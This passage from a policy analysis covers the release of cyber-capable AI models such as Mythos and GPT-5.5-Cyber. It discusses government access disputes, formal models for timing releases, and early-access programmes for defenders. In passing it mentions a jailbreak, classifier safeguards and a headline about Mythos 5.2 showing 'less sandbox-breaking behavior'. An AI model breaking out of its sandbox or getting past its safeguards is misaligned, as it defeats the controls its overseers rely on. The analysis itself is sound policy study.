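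A month later the NSA (2026) and other agencies warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models, which is an argument for limiting access. Kosiba has called China a threat "in every domain", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Hot competition’*, but people who agree about the threat can still disagree about whether to sell the models quickly or guard them closely.

Fear of blame adds a bias towards restriction. Voters can see when an attack follows a release, but not when a hospital would have stopped an attack if the government had let it use the model. Before anyone has raised an alarm, though, politicians may find it safest to leave the choice to the developer, so that they can't be blamed for approving the wrong model. The administration's behaviour in June fits this pattern. Its executive order ruled out mandatory licensing, and ten days later, after a report of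 a jailbreak, the administration barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. But officials may simply have learned something new and reacted to it.

### Senator Warner's account

Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the most alarming public claim about a model's effect on government networks. He said at a Senate hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks, and named General Rudd as his source.

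TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* called the remark Senate testimony, but neither Warner nor Rudd was a witness at the hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026). The four witnesses came from a trade association, two think tanks and the research group AI Now. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing before release, as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains, so he had a reason to choose a striking example. His committee post also means he could have heard such a thing from Rudd.

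Twelve days later, an unnamed American official gave the Associated Press a weaker version. In *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, the official describes an exercise that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies ran through Project Glasswing. The official said Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Reuters covered the story in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*, but could not immediately verify it.

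Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, also warned against taking the words literally. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and regretted leaving out the caveats.

Several important details remain unverified:

- what Rudd told Warner
- how many systems the exercise covered
- whether Mythos got into any of them
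- how much access the testers gave it at the start

The official's version is easier to believe. AISI's tests in April supported only the conclusion that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. Breaking into almost all of the government's classified systems would be far harder.

Even the weaker version of the claim gives the NSA a strong reason to want such models early, since it can fix the flaws in its own networks before an enemy finds them. The NSA also has a reason to keep the details secret, because a list of the affected systems would help an attacker. But with that secrecy, Congress has to decide whether to require testing when few people can check the claim.

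### What agencies and developers each know

Intelligence agencies can learn which companies foreign hackers are targeting and which flaws they are already exploiting. Developers mostly can't, and a company alone is poorly equipped to resist a foreign intelligence service. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* therefore proposes that agencies identify foreign attempts to steal models and quickly warn the developers, through classified channels where necessary. The NSA shared this kind of information in its public warning about distillation, but a public notice can't include the most sensitive evidence.

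Developers know about models that nobody outside the company has seen. The Cipher Brief article raises the possibility that Chinese hackers could break into an American developer and learn more about its unreleased models than American officials know. Testing before release doesn't fully solve this problem. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI meant only for internal use, so a review that begins shortly before a public release might never have covered it.

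Agencies also struggle to measure a model's abilities without help, even after they receive it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told CNN that CAISI had fewer staff and less computing power than the big technology companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). By May the centre had nonetheless completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers can help by explaining how to get the best performance from a model, since a tester who uses it badly may conclude that it is harmless.

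This division of knowledge has exceptions. Developers see some threats before governments do, because hackers use their products. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group linked to China had used its Claude model for a largely automated spying operation. Agencies can also learn things about a model that its developer can't. Testing Mythos on classified networks, for example, required both Anthropic's model and the agencies that run those networks.

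Developers and governments both have reasons to withhold information. A developer may be ordered to restrict its product if it reports a dangerous ability, and an agency that explains a threat may reveal how it learned of it. The classified benchmark could lead them to share even less, because the NSA may decide that a model is dangerous without telling its developer why.

### Whether officials are better judges of national risk

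The best argument for leaving the decision to officials is that they can consider harm to everyone. A developer loses revenue when it delays a model but bears only part of the harm when criminals misuse it. Officials have no sales to protect, and they answer to elected leaders. They may also know that a foreign group is preparing an attack for which the model would be useful, a danger the developer could miss even if it judged its own model perfectly.

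The June restrictions are the main evidence against them. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, reviewed the research behind the reported jailbreak and agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was narrow, TechSpot reports. More than 100 security experts and company leaders also asked the government to lift the restrictions, in a letter quoted by the Associated Press. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking away strong defensive tools without a good reason was dangerous. Many signatories used AI models in their own security work, which gave them an interest in keeping access but also a basis for comparing Mythos with the alternatives.

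On the public evidence, the officials overreacted to the jailbreak. They may have had secret evidence that would justify the decision, but an outsider can't give much weight to evidence that officials have neither shown nor described.

A model adds to national risk to the extent that it lets an attacker do more than the models already available. Officials usually know more about the attackers, while developers and independent experts know more about the models. The NSA knows something about both, but it gains from having models before others do. CAISI is a more neutral judge because it has no intelligence operations to protect and sells no models, although it belongs to a department that wants American companies to sell more.

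## Formal models of when to release a cyber-capable model

A developer and an official can agree on every fact about an AI model and still prefer different release dates, because they count different losses. Formal models make these losses explicit by giving each party a payoff and calculating the release date that maximises it. A reader can then change one assumption at a time to see how far the date moves.

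Economists studied a similar problem before AI models could find software flaws. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, asked how long a software maker should have to fix a vulnerability before the public learns of it. In their model, a social planner (an imaginary authority that counts everyone's gains and losses) sets the deadline, and the maker decides when to release a patch. The maker typically takes longer than is best for society, so the planner shortens the deadline. With a cyber-capable AI model, the planner may instead worry that the developer will release the model before defenders have had time to use it.

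### A race between attacker and defender

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of a cyber-capable model as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker, played over 48 one-week rounds.

1. The developer chooses a pre-release window of W weeks. During the window the defender has the new AI model and the attacker has only the previous one. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The developer can also choose an embargo, which keeps the new model from both sides for the whole game.
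2. Each week the defender takes one step on one flaw. It has to find the flaw, write a patch, test the patch and ship it. After that, another 11% of machines install the patch each week, so full protection takes about nine more weeks.
3. Each week the attacker also takes one step. It has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then use the exploit every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can instead compare the old and new versions of the software, see what changed and build an exploit from that.
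4. Most steps can fail. The chance of success depends on which AI model that side has, and a side that fails can try again the next week.
5. An attack on a flaw that nobody has patched does one unit of damage a week. If half the machines have the patch, it does half a unit.

The researchers solve the game backwards. They work out each side's best move in the last week, then in the week before, and so on to the start. This gives the damage that the developer should expect for every possible window, and the developer picks the window with the highest payoff:

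developer's payoff = defender welfare − (delay cost per week × weeks withheld)

Defender welfare is minus the sum of the expected damage and a small penalty for each step the defender takes. The delay cost is what the developer loses each week that the public doesn't have the model.

### Why the gap matters more than the level

The game needs a weekly success rate for each step, but nobody has measured these rates. Landolt and colleagues had five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimate them from benchmark results. For Mythos Preview, the average estimates were 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for building an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it.

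A step with a 31% chance of success each week takes 1/0.31, or about 3.2, weeks on average. Adding up these times for all the steps gives the average time each side needs for a single flaw. The table shows the totals for the five AI models the panel rated, with one week allowed for the defender to ship its patch.

| AI model that both sides have | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
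|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready about three weeks before the patch ships. If only the defender has it and the attacker still uses Opus 4.6, the defender ships the patch after 10 weeks and the attacker needs 12. The defender's work is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from slowing the attacker.

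Giving both sides a better model barely helps the defender. When both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency in the game rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and defender welfare goes from −13.79 to −13.22. Attackers strike sooner and more often, but patches also arrive sooner, and the two effects roughly cancel. The paper calls this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. An embargo doesn't help the defender much either, because it leaves both sides with the same older model.

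The attacker pulled ahead because, in the panel's estimates, building exploits improved faster than writing and testing patches. Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of steps, but that explains only part of it, since the list was just as long with GPT-4o and the defender still shipped first on average. If later models improved patching faster than exploit building, giving the same model to both sides could help the defender. The finding that the gap matters more than the level therefore depends on the rates the panel estimated and may not hold for every future model.

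### The 24-week window

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws and a delay cost of 0.05 units a week, the best window is 24 weeks. Compared with public release, this window cuts the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises defender welfare by 3.48 units. The total delay cost is 24 × 0.05 = 1.20 units, so the developer's payoff is 3.48 − 1.20 = 2.28 units higher than under public release.

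A longer window would add little. When the attacker stays at Opus 4.6's level, defender welfare is 3.75 units higher than under public release, and the 24-week window achieves 93% of that gain. Another 24 weeks would add about 0.27 units but lose a further 1.20.

The window gives the defender an average of 3.48 / 24 = 0.145 units of protection per week of delay, so it is worse than public release if the delay cost exceeds 0.145 units per week. A shorter window might still be better than either, and the researchers found that the best window shrinks in steps as the delay cost rises.

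The delay cost of 0.05 was chosen because it gives a window between the extremes, as no data on real delay costs were available. If a week's delay costs the developer $100 million, a delay cost of 0.05 implies that one fully exposed flaw does $2 billion of damage a week. That is a lot for a single flaw, but the game has only two flaws, and a real model may find thousands.

The payoff also counts all the damage to defenders as the developer's own, although real developers bear only part of it. A developer that bears a tenth of the damage gains 0.35 units from the 24-week window and loses 1.20. It would have to bear more than about 34% of the damage to prefer this window to immediate release. The researchers acknowledge that a developer's chosen window can fall short of the social optimum, and they leave closing that gap to future work.

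### How far to trust the number

The finding that a pre-release window is the best choice is more robust than the finding about how long it should be. Landolt and colleagues tested the first finding by drawing new success rates at random, based on the spread of the panel's answers, 150 times for each of four steps between successive AI models. A window was the best choice in 80% of draws for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and in 95% for the step to Mythos Preview. The percentages for the other two steps were in between.

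These percentages probably overstate the certainty. The five simulated experts had different instructions but were all the same language model, GPT-5.1, reading the same evidence, so they may share its mistakes. If GPT-5.1 overestimates how quickly attackers build exploits, all five probably will too, and the spread of their answers won't reveal the error.

The random draws also used only one flaw. With one flaw, the median best window for Mythos Preview was 12 weeks, half the 24 weeks the researchers found with two. They could not go beyond three flaws because the number of situations to calculate grows exponentially with the number of flaws. No one can tell from this game how long the window should be when a model finds thousands of flaws. More flaws mean more work for defenders, which suggests a longer window. But the game has a single defender taking one step a week, while in reality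 many teams work at once, which could shorten it.

Anthropic itself waited a shorter time, releasing Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. That is at the low end of the game's range for one flaw, where the middle 80% of draws fall between 9 and 15 weeks. The comparison is loose because the game doesn't include safeguards, and Fable 5's may have kept some of the model's skill from attackers after the release.

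Several other assumptions affect the result:

- **Perfect observation.** The defender can see how far the attacker has got with every flaw and can plan around it. Real defenders usually can't, so real damage would be higher under every policy. The researchers argue that this doesn't change which policy is best, because the protection comes from the difference in AI models.
- **No leaks and no rivals.** The attacker never gets the new model, or an equally good one, before the window ends. In practice a rival's model, such as GPT-5.5, can end the defender's advantage early.
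- **Steady defenders.** The defender works equally hard however long the window is. Arora and colleagues found that software makers patch faster when the deadline is closer, so part of a long window might be wasted.
- **An attacker who only wants to do damage.** Attacks cost the attacker nothing. Real criminals have to pay for their operations and would probably attack less.

The game is more useful for showing where help would do the most good. The speed of writing and testing patches affected the damage more than any of the attacker's skills. Faster installation also helps because it stops attackers from learning from the patch. With two flaws, attackers used that route up to 54% of the time when machines were slow to install patches, and hardly ever when 45% or more of machines installed them each week. A developer that gives defenders early access but doesn't help them test and install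 patches therefore neglects the slowest part of their work.

### When attackers have another way to get the capability

The assumption about leaks matters most, since a window only helps if it delays attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this. An attacker who can't get a restricted AI model may steal it, distil it, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. Commey calls any of these a substitute if it is good enough for the task. Restriction could delay a volunteer who maintains a small piece of open-source software more than a well-funded criminal group, because the group may find a substitute quickly while the volunteer may have none.

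In the model, each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers find one at a rate of 0.95 a year (λ_S), so their average wait is 1/0.95, or 1.05 years. The rate for defenders is 0.70 a year (λ_D), an average wait of 1.43 years. Both rates are illustrative assumptions.

To compare the two groups, Commey adds up the time each spends with the capability and gives later years less weight, using a discount rate ρ of 0.35 a year. The total for a group with rate λ is:

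discounted years of access = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

Under restriction, attackers have the capability for 2.09 discounted years and defenders for 1.90, a difference of about two months. Commey calls this access inversion, and it happens if and only if attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do.

Access inversion weakens the case for restriction but doesn't prove that release is better, because a public release also helps opportunistic attackers, who would misuse the model if it were easy to get but wouldn't look for a substitute. If the model is equally useful to everyone, then at the baseline rates and over a one-year horizon, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute and would gain from a release. Almost all opportunists would gain, because almost none would have found another route. Whether this makes release a mistake depends on how many opportunists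 there are, how much harm they do and whether safeguards stop them.

Commey compares four policies by their effect on society:

- controlled access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release
- open weights with safeguards
- open weights with few restrictions

With the baseline numbers, early access for defenders ranks first and open weights with safeguards a close second. The best early-access window is 1.72 years, but the model caps the window at two years, and Commey warns against treating the result as a recommended length.

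The policy that ranks first depends mostly on the choice of inputs. Commey recalculated the ranking for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Open weights with safeguards won in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted open weights in 6.8%. These shares describe the chosen combinations and are not probabilities. Narrowing the range of each input reduced controlled access's share to 7.7%, and widening it raised the share to 32.3%. The size of the benefits from wide access mattered at least as much as how fast attackers found substitutes.

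Commey's categories also differ from those of Landolt and colleagues. Commey counts even a model that anyone can use through a website as controlled access, because the developer can monitor users and switch the model off. Most of Commey's comparisons are therefore about whether to let people download a model, but the reasoning about substitutes also applies to a programme such as Project Glasswing.

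### The chance that defenders finish first

Commey's most useful formula for a restricted programme gives the chance that a typical selected defender puts its protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window ends. Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders finish, and τ the length of the window in years. Then:

chance of a head start = μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S) × τ))

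The fraction on the left is the chance that the defender would beat the attackers if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose defenders finish at a rate of 2 a year, or after six months on average, and the window lasts half a year. With λ_S at 0.95, the fraction is 2 / 2.95 = 0.678. The part in brackets is 1 − e^(−1.475) = 0.771. The chance of a head start is 0.678 × 0.771, or about 52%. The chance that attackers find a substitute first is 25%, and the chance that neither side has finished when the public gets the model is 23%.

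| Change to the example | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Window of one year | 64% |
| Window that never closes | 68% |
| Defenders finish twice as fast | 74% |
| Attackers find a substitute after 5.5 months on average | 42% |
| Window of 30 days | 15% |

Doubling the defenders' speed helps more than doubling the window, or even keeping it open forever. This agrees with Landolt and colleagues' finding about testing patches. A government that wants safer networks might get more from paying for engineers than from asking a developer to delay release.

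The 5.5-month wait is the midpoint of AISI's finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. It is only a rough guide to how long attackers need to get a substitute. They may steal one sooner, or take longer because a downloaded model is too large for them to run. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. The 30-day row matches the longest government review under Executive Order 14409, though most defenders wouldn't have the model during that time.

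The same substitution rate also weakens the 24-week window from the earlier game. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year, they have a 35% chance of finding one before the 24 weeks end. In that case, the window would protect defenders for only part of its length, though the developer would still pay for all of it.

The formula leaves out patches that don't work, leaks from the selected defenders and differences between organisations. A large browser maker may finish patching in weeks and a rural hospital in years, so an average rate would understate the hospital's delay.

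### What developers and society each maximise

Commey writes the developer's objective and society's side by side:

developer's objective = profit − χ × harm

social welfare = benefits to everyone − harm − one-time losses that nobody can reverse

χ is the share of the harm that the developer bears, between 0 and 1. Harm and benefits are both totals over time, with later years discounted. The irreversible losses include the expected loss from releasing parameters that nobody can withdraw.

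A low χ makes a developer too willing to release a dangerous model, but the equations also allow for too much restriction. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers collects subscriptions and usage data and makes its customers more dependent on it, whether or not the restriction delays any attacker. Society gains little from this, and flaws that excluded defenders would have fixed go unfixed. Commey concludes that a developer's ranking of the policies is a poor guide to which is best for society.

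Restriction affects profit differently in the two papers. Landolt and colleagues assume that every week of withholding costs the developer money, which fits a model that only 50 partners can use. Commey argues that restriction can be profitable, which fits a model that is sold to the public but can't be downloaded. A developer could easily release the first kind of model too early and restrict the second kind too much.

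### A government that also wants to attack

Neither paper includes a government that wants to use the model against foreign networks. Governments have long had to weigh attacking such networks against defending their own. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*, by Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, models nations that must choose between sharing what they know about vulnerabilities to protect themselves and using insecure software as a strategic asset.

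This illustration adds such a government to Commey's head-start formula. Its numbers are invented and come from neither paper. Suppose that society avoids 100 units of harm if defenders finish first, and loses 20 units for each year of delay. Defenders finish at a rate of 2 a year and attackers find substitutes at 0.95, as before. The developer bears 20% of the harm. The government counts all the harm, and also gains 100 units a year from spying until defenders fix the flaws or its targets find a substitute. The targets find substitutes at the same rate as the attackers.

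An extra week is worth less the longer the window has lasted, because one side or the other has probably finished by then. Each party's best window ends when the value of another week falls to the loss from delaying that week. Its length in years is ln(V/L)/2.95, where V is the yearly value at the start and L is the yearly loss from delay.

| Who chooses | Yearly value at the start | Calculation | Preferred window |
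|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20 × 2 = 40 | ln(40 / 20) / 2.95 | 12 weeks |
| Social planner | 100 × 2 = 200 | ln(200 / 20) / 2.95 | 41 weeks |
| Government that also spies | 200 + 100 = 300 | ln(300 / 20) / 2.95 | 48 weeks |

A developer that bore 10% of the harm or less would release the model immediately. Whether the developer or the planner would release first depends on the cost of delay, which is the same for everyone in the table, but delay can cost society more than it costs the developer. If society lost 100 units a year from delay and the developer still lost 20, the planner would choose 12 weeks, the same as the developer. If society lost more than that, the developer would hold the model back for too long.

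The planner's and the spying government's preferred windows differ by only seven weeks, since both want defenders to finish first. They would disagree much more about who should have the model. An agency that cared only about spying and the downsides of delay would want a window of 28 weeks if defenders also had the model, but 88 weeks if it had the model to itself. The window would be longer because the flaws it exploited would last until its targets found a substitute.

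The NSA differs from that agency because it also has networks to defend. But when a government asks for a longer window, the developer has reason to ask which defenders will have access to the model during that time.

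## Restricted-access programmes: who receives the model and what it achieved

Developers drew up the first lists of defenders who would get early access to cyber-capable models. Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing itself, while OpenAI asked defenders to apply. In both cases, recipients normally use the model through an account that the developer can monitor and close, instead of receiving a copy.

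### How defenders get access

Suppose a hospital group's security team wants to check that a patch really stops a known attack. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), it would go through these steps:

1. The team applies and shows who it is. For the later Daybreak programme, applicants must be willing to share extended personal information, according to Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*.
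2. It secures its accounts. Since 1 June, individuals who use the most permissive models have needed a login that resists phishing (fake pages that steal passwords). An organisation can instead attest that its own login system does this.
3. It gets a level of access. Ordinary GPT-5.5 has the standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access refuses fewer defensive requests, and GPT-5.5-Cyber refuses the fewest.
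4. OpenAI monitors for misuse. Even for approved users, its safeguards are meant to block password theft, the spread of malware and attacks on other people's systems.

OpenAI illustrated the access levels with a published flaw in a common web tool. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered a program that checks for the affected version. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also built a program to do that. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

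A user's purpose is harder to check than their identity, because a hospital and a criminal would ask for the same exploit. OpenAI says that wider access depends on being more certain who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. A dishonest employee of an approved company would pass the identity check, so developers also need to monitor how approved users use the model.

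Some defenders receive a model's results without using the model themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which security companies such as CrowdStrike and Accenture use the models on their customers' behalf. The safeguards can include agreed limits on what to test, logging and human oversight. Anthropic has a similar product, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws. This is harder to misuse than open-ended access because the customer mostly receives a list of flaws. However, a dishonest customer could submit somebody else's code.

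OpenAI did not explain in May how it would remove a recipient that broke the rules. Users have lost access for other reasons. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, government restrictions in June cut off users of Mythos 5, and Anthropic later restored the model to a smaller group. Subsidies also run out, so a water company that comes to rely on free credits will eventually have to pay for the model or do without it.

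### Glasswing, Trusted Access and Daybreak compared

By August OpenAI was calling its wider programme Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's mainline models for common security work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised cyber models for more sensitive work, such as simulated attacks. The table compares OpenAI's programmes with Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
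| Selection | Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners; organisations can now also apply through its Cyber Verification Program | Defenders apply |
| Recipients | About 50 organisations in April, about 200 from 2 June | 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by 3 September |
| Main offer at first | A model that the public could not use | A public model with fewer refusals |
| Support | Up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other help over six months |

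OpenAI approved more recipients than Glasswing did, but it did not necessarily take a greater risk. Anyone could use GPT-5.5, so approval changed only which tasks it would perform, whereas a Glasswing partner received a model that its competitors and attackers could not buy.

The $1 billion comes from OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), which gives priority to water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the commitment consists of credits, access and training rather than cash. OpenAI presumably values the credits at its own prices, so they probably cost it less than $1 billion. OpenAI announced the commitment on the day it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

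In June OpenAI started Patch the Planet, in which its models and outside experts fix flaws in open-source software; more than 30 projects had joined, including Python and cURL, ITPro reported. In August it gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of its newest model. Many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In September OpenAI promised every verified government body Daybreak Blue at half price, and Red on request at the normal price.

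Anthropic also moved towards applications. In November it released Mythos 5.2 through an expanded Cyber Verification Program and let business customers outside the programme use the model through Claude Security, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports. The public version, Fable 5.2, has the same underlying model. When someone asks Fable for an exploit, a classifier blocks the request and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

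Anthropic's restriction therefore depends on safeguards as well as on who has an account. In April an attacker needed a way into the Glasswing group to use Mythos. By November anyone could buy Fable, and a good enough jailbreak of it might give an attacker many of Mythos's capabilities. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cyber requests than its predecessor and that its safeguards are as robust as before. Both claims can be true if the old classifiers were blocking a lot of harmless work.

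### The differential-access scheme

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls this general strategy differential access. A developer shapes who can use a cyber-capable model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* describes three approaches, which become stricter as models become more powerful:

- *Promote access* suits lower-risk abilities. The developer makes them widely available and encourages important defenders to adopt them.
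- *Manage access* suits medium-risk abilities. The developer controls distribution and gives certain defenders priority.
- *Deny by default* suits higher-risk abilities. Only selected defenders receive them.

Defenders keep some access even under the strictest approach. A developer is supposed to choose an approach based on what the model can do, how capable the defenders are, and what role they have. Glasswing was close to "deny by default" at its launch, and Trusted Access was a form of "manage access". The scheme assumes that a developer can tell how dangerous a model is before choosing. This is difficult when a newer checkpoint of the same model performs much better, as happened with Mythos Preview.

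Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt of IAPS argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that developers' programmes leave important gaps. They say federal agencies and critical infrastructure seemed less involved than large technology and security companies. Developers can't see classified intelligence about which systems foreign hackers are targeting. Some software belongs to the government, so no Glasswing partner is responsible for fixing it.

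Their other complaints are about what happens after a defender gets the model. A power company needs staff who can build it into daily work. A hospital often can't stop its systems to install a patch, so a long list of new flaws may help attackers more than the hospital. Mythos also cost about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and every recipient becomes a target for someone who wants to use the model without permission.

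The memo describes the programmes roughly as they stood in the spring, and both companies have since addressed part of the criticism. Anthropic added power, water and healthcare organisations in June. OpenAI made water companies and local governments a priority in September and is also paying for training. Government-owned software remains a gap that developers can't close alone, because an agency has to let them see the code.

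### The dispute of April 2026

In late April Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to Glasswing, for a total of about 120. The White House objected, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Officials were worried about security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve that many organisations without hindering the government's own use of the model.

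Relations between the two sides had only just begun to improve. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label in court, but Amodei had met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary that month. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House was also drafting an executive action to let agencies use Anthropic's models despite the label. The article describes this as contradicting the White House's opposition to wider access. The two positions would be consistent if officials wanted to secure the government's own access to the model before others got more of it.

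The security worry had some basis. Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the programme. Anthropic said it was investigating, and the details remained unclear.

A larger programme gives intruders more accounts to try, but how well the recipients protect their accounts can matter as much as how many recipients there are. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a 1% chance every month of letting an outsider in. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a month is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. It rises to 70% with 120 organisations and 87% with 200. But if better security cut each organisation's chance to 0.25%, a programme with 200 members would be no more likely to leak than the original one with 50.

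The security objection served the public, who would suffer from an attack, and the officials who would be blamed for it. An intelligence agency might also have preferred fewer partners fixing flaws, though the reports don't show that this influenced the White House.

The objection about computing capacity protected the government's interests as a customer, because seventy new organisations would have competed with the NSA and other agencies for the same chips. It had nothing to do with how dangerous the model was. The NSA's defensive work might justify some priority, but other organisations would then wait longer to check their own software.

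Anthropic had its own reasons to expand the programme. More partners meant more repaired software, which was the programme's purpose, and probably more paying customers later. In the short run, though, expansion would have used scarce capacity to serve organisations that Anthropic was partly subsidising.

On 2 June, the day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic expanded the programme anyway, adding about 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. The new members were in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the decision followed several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, and that each new member had to meet security requirements before getting access.

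The White House therefore seems to have delayed the expansion by about a month and may have helped to tighten the conditions. Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether it had found more computing capacity or promised the government priority. It also declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Withholding the names makes the members harder to target but prevents outsiders from judging whether Anthropic chose them well.

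### What the developers counted

Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

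Fixing flaws took longer than finding them. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos found 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and judged that about 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

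The figures for flaws of every severity were worse. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 and knew of only 97 patches, according to its public count, which Coopersmith (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic answers that details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, and that most maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing them. That is a good reason to keep a particular flaw secret, but an independent auditor could still check the total.

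OpenAI's open-source work has a better record on patches than Anthropic's. By the start of November, OpenAI's experts and models had raised 1,885 possible flaws in 65 projects and written 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. The accepted patches equal 24% of the findings, compared with 6% for Anthropic in May. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic because OpenAI's count came months later, and one patch may fix several findings. Still, overworked volunteers would plausibly respond faster to a tested fix than to another report.

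Mozilla's later experience suggests that one early-access period may not be enough to make a product safe. Even if defenders fix everything one model can find, an attacker may find more with the next. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said each generation of Claude had left Firefox with fewer and subtler flaws, Help Net Security reports. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1.

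### A test against firms without access

Companies' own counts can't show what would have happened without the programme. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, tried to estimate this from public vulnerability records. He compared 13 Glasswing firms (the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models.

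The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the growth in disclosures between the two groups. If disclosures rose by 150% at the Glasswing firms and by 10% at the Chinese firms, only the extra growth would count as an effect of access. This works if disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without access. Mosk found no significant difference between the groups' trends before the Glasswing firms got access. When he repeated the analysis as if the programme had started a year earlier, he found no effect, as one would expect.

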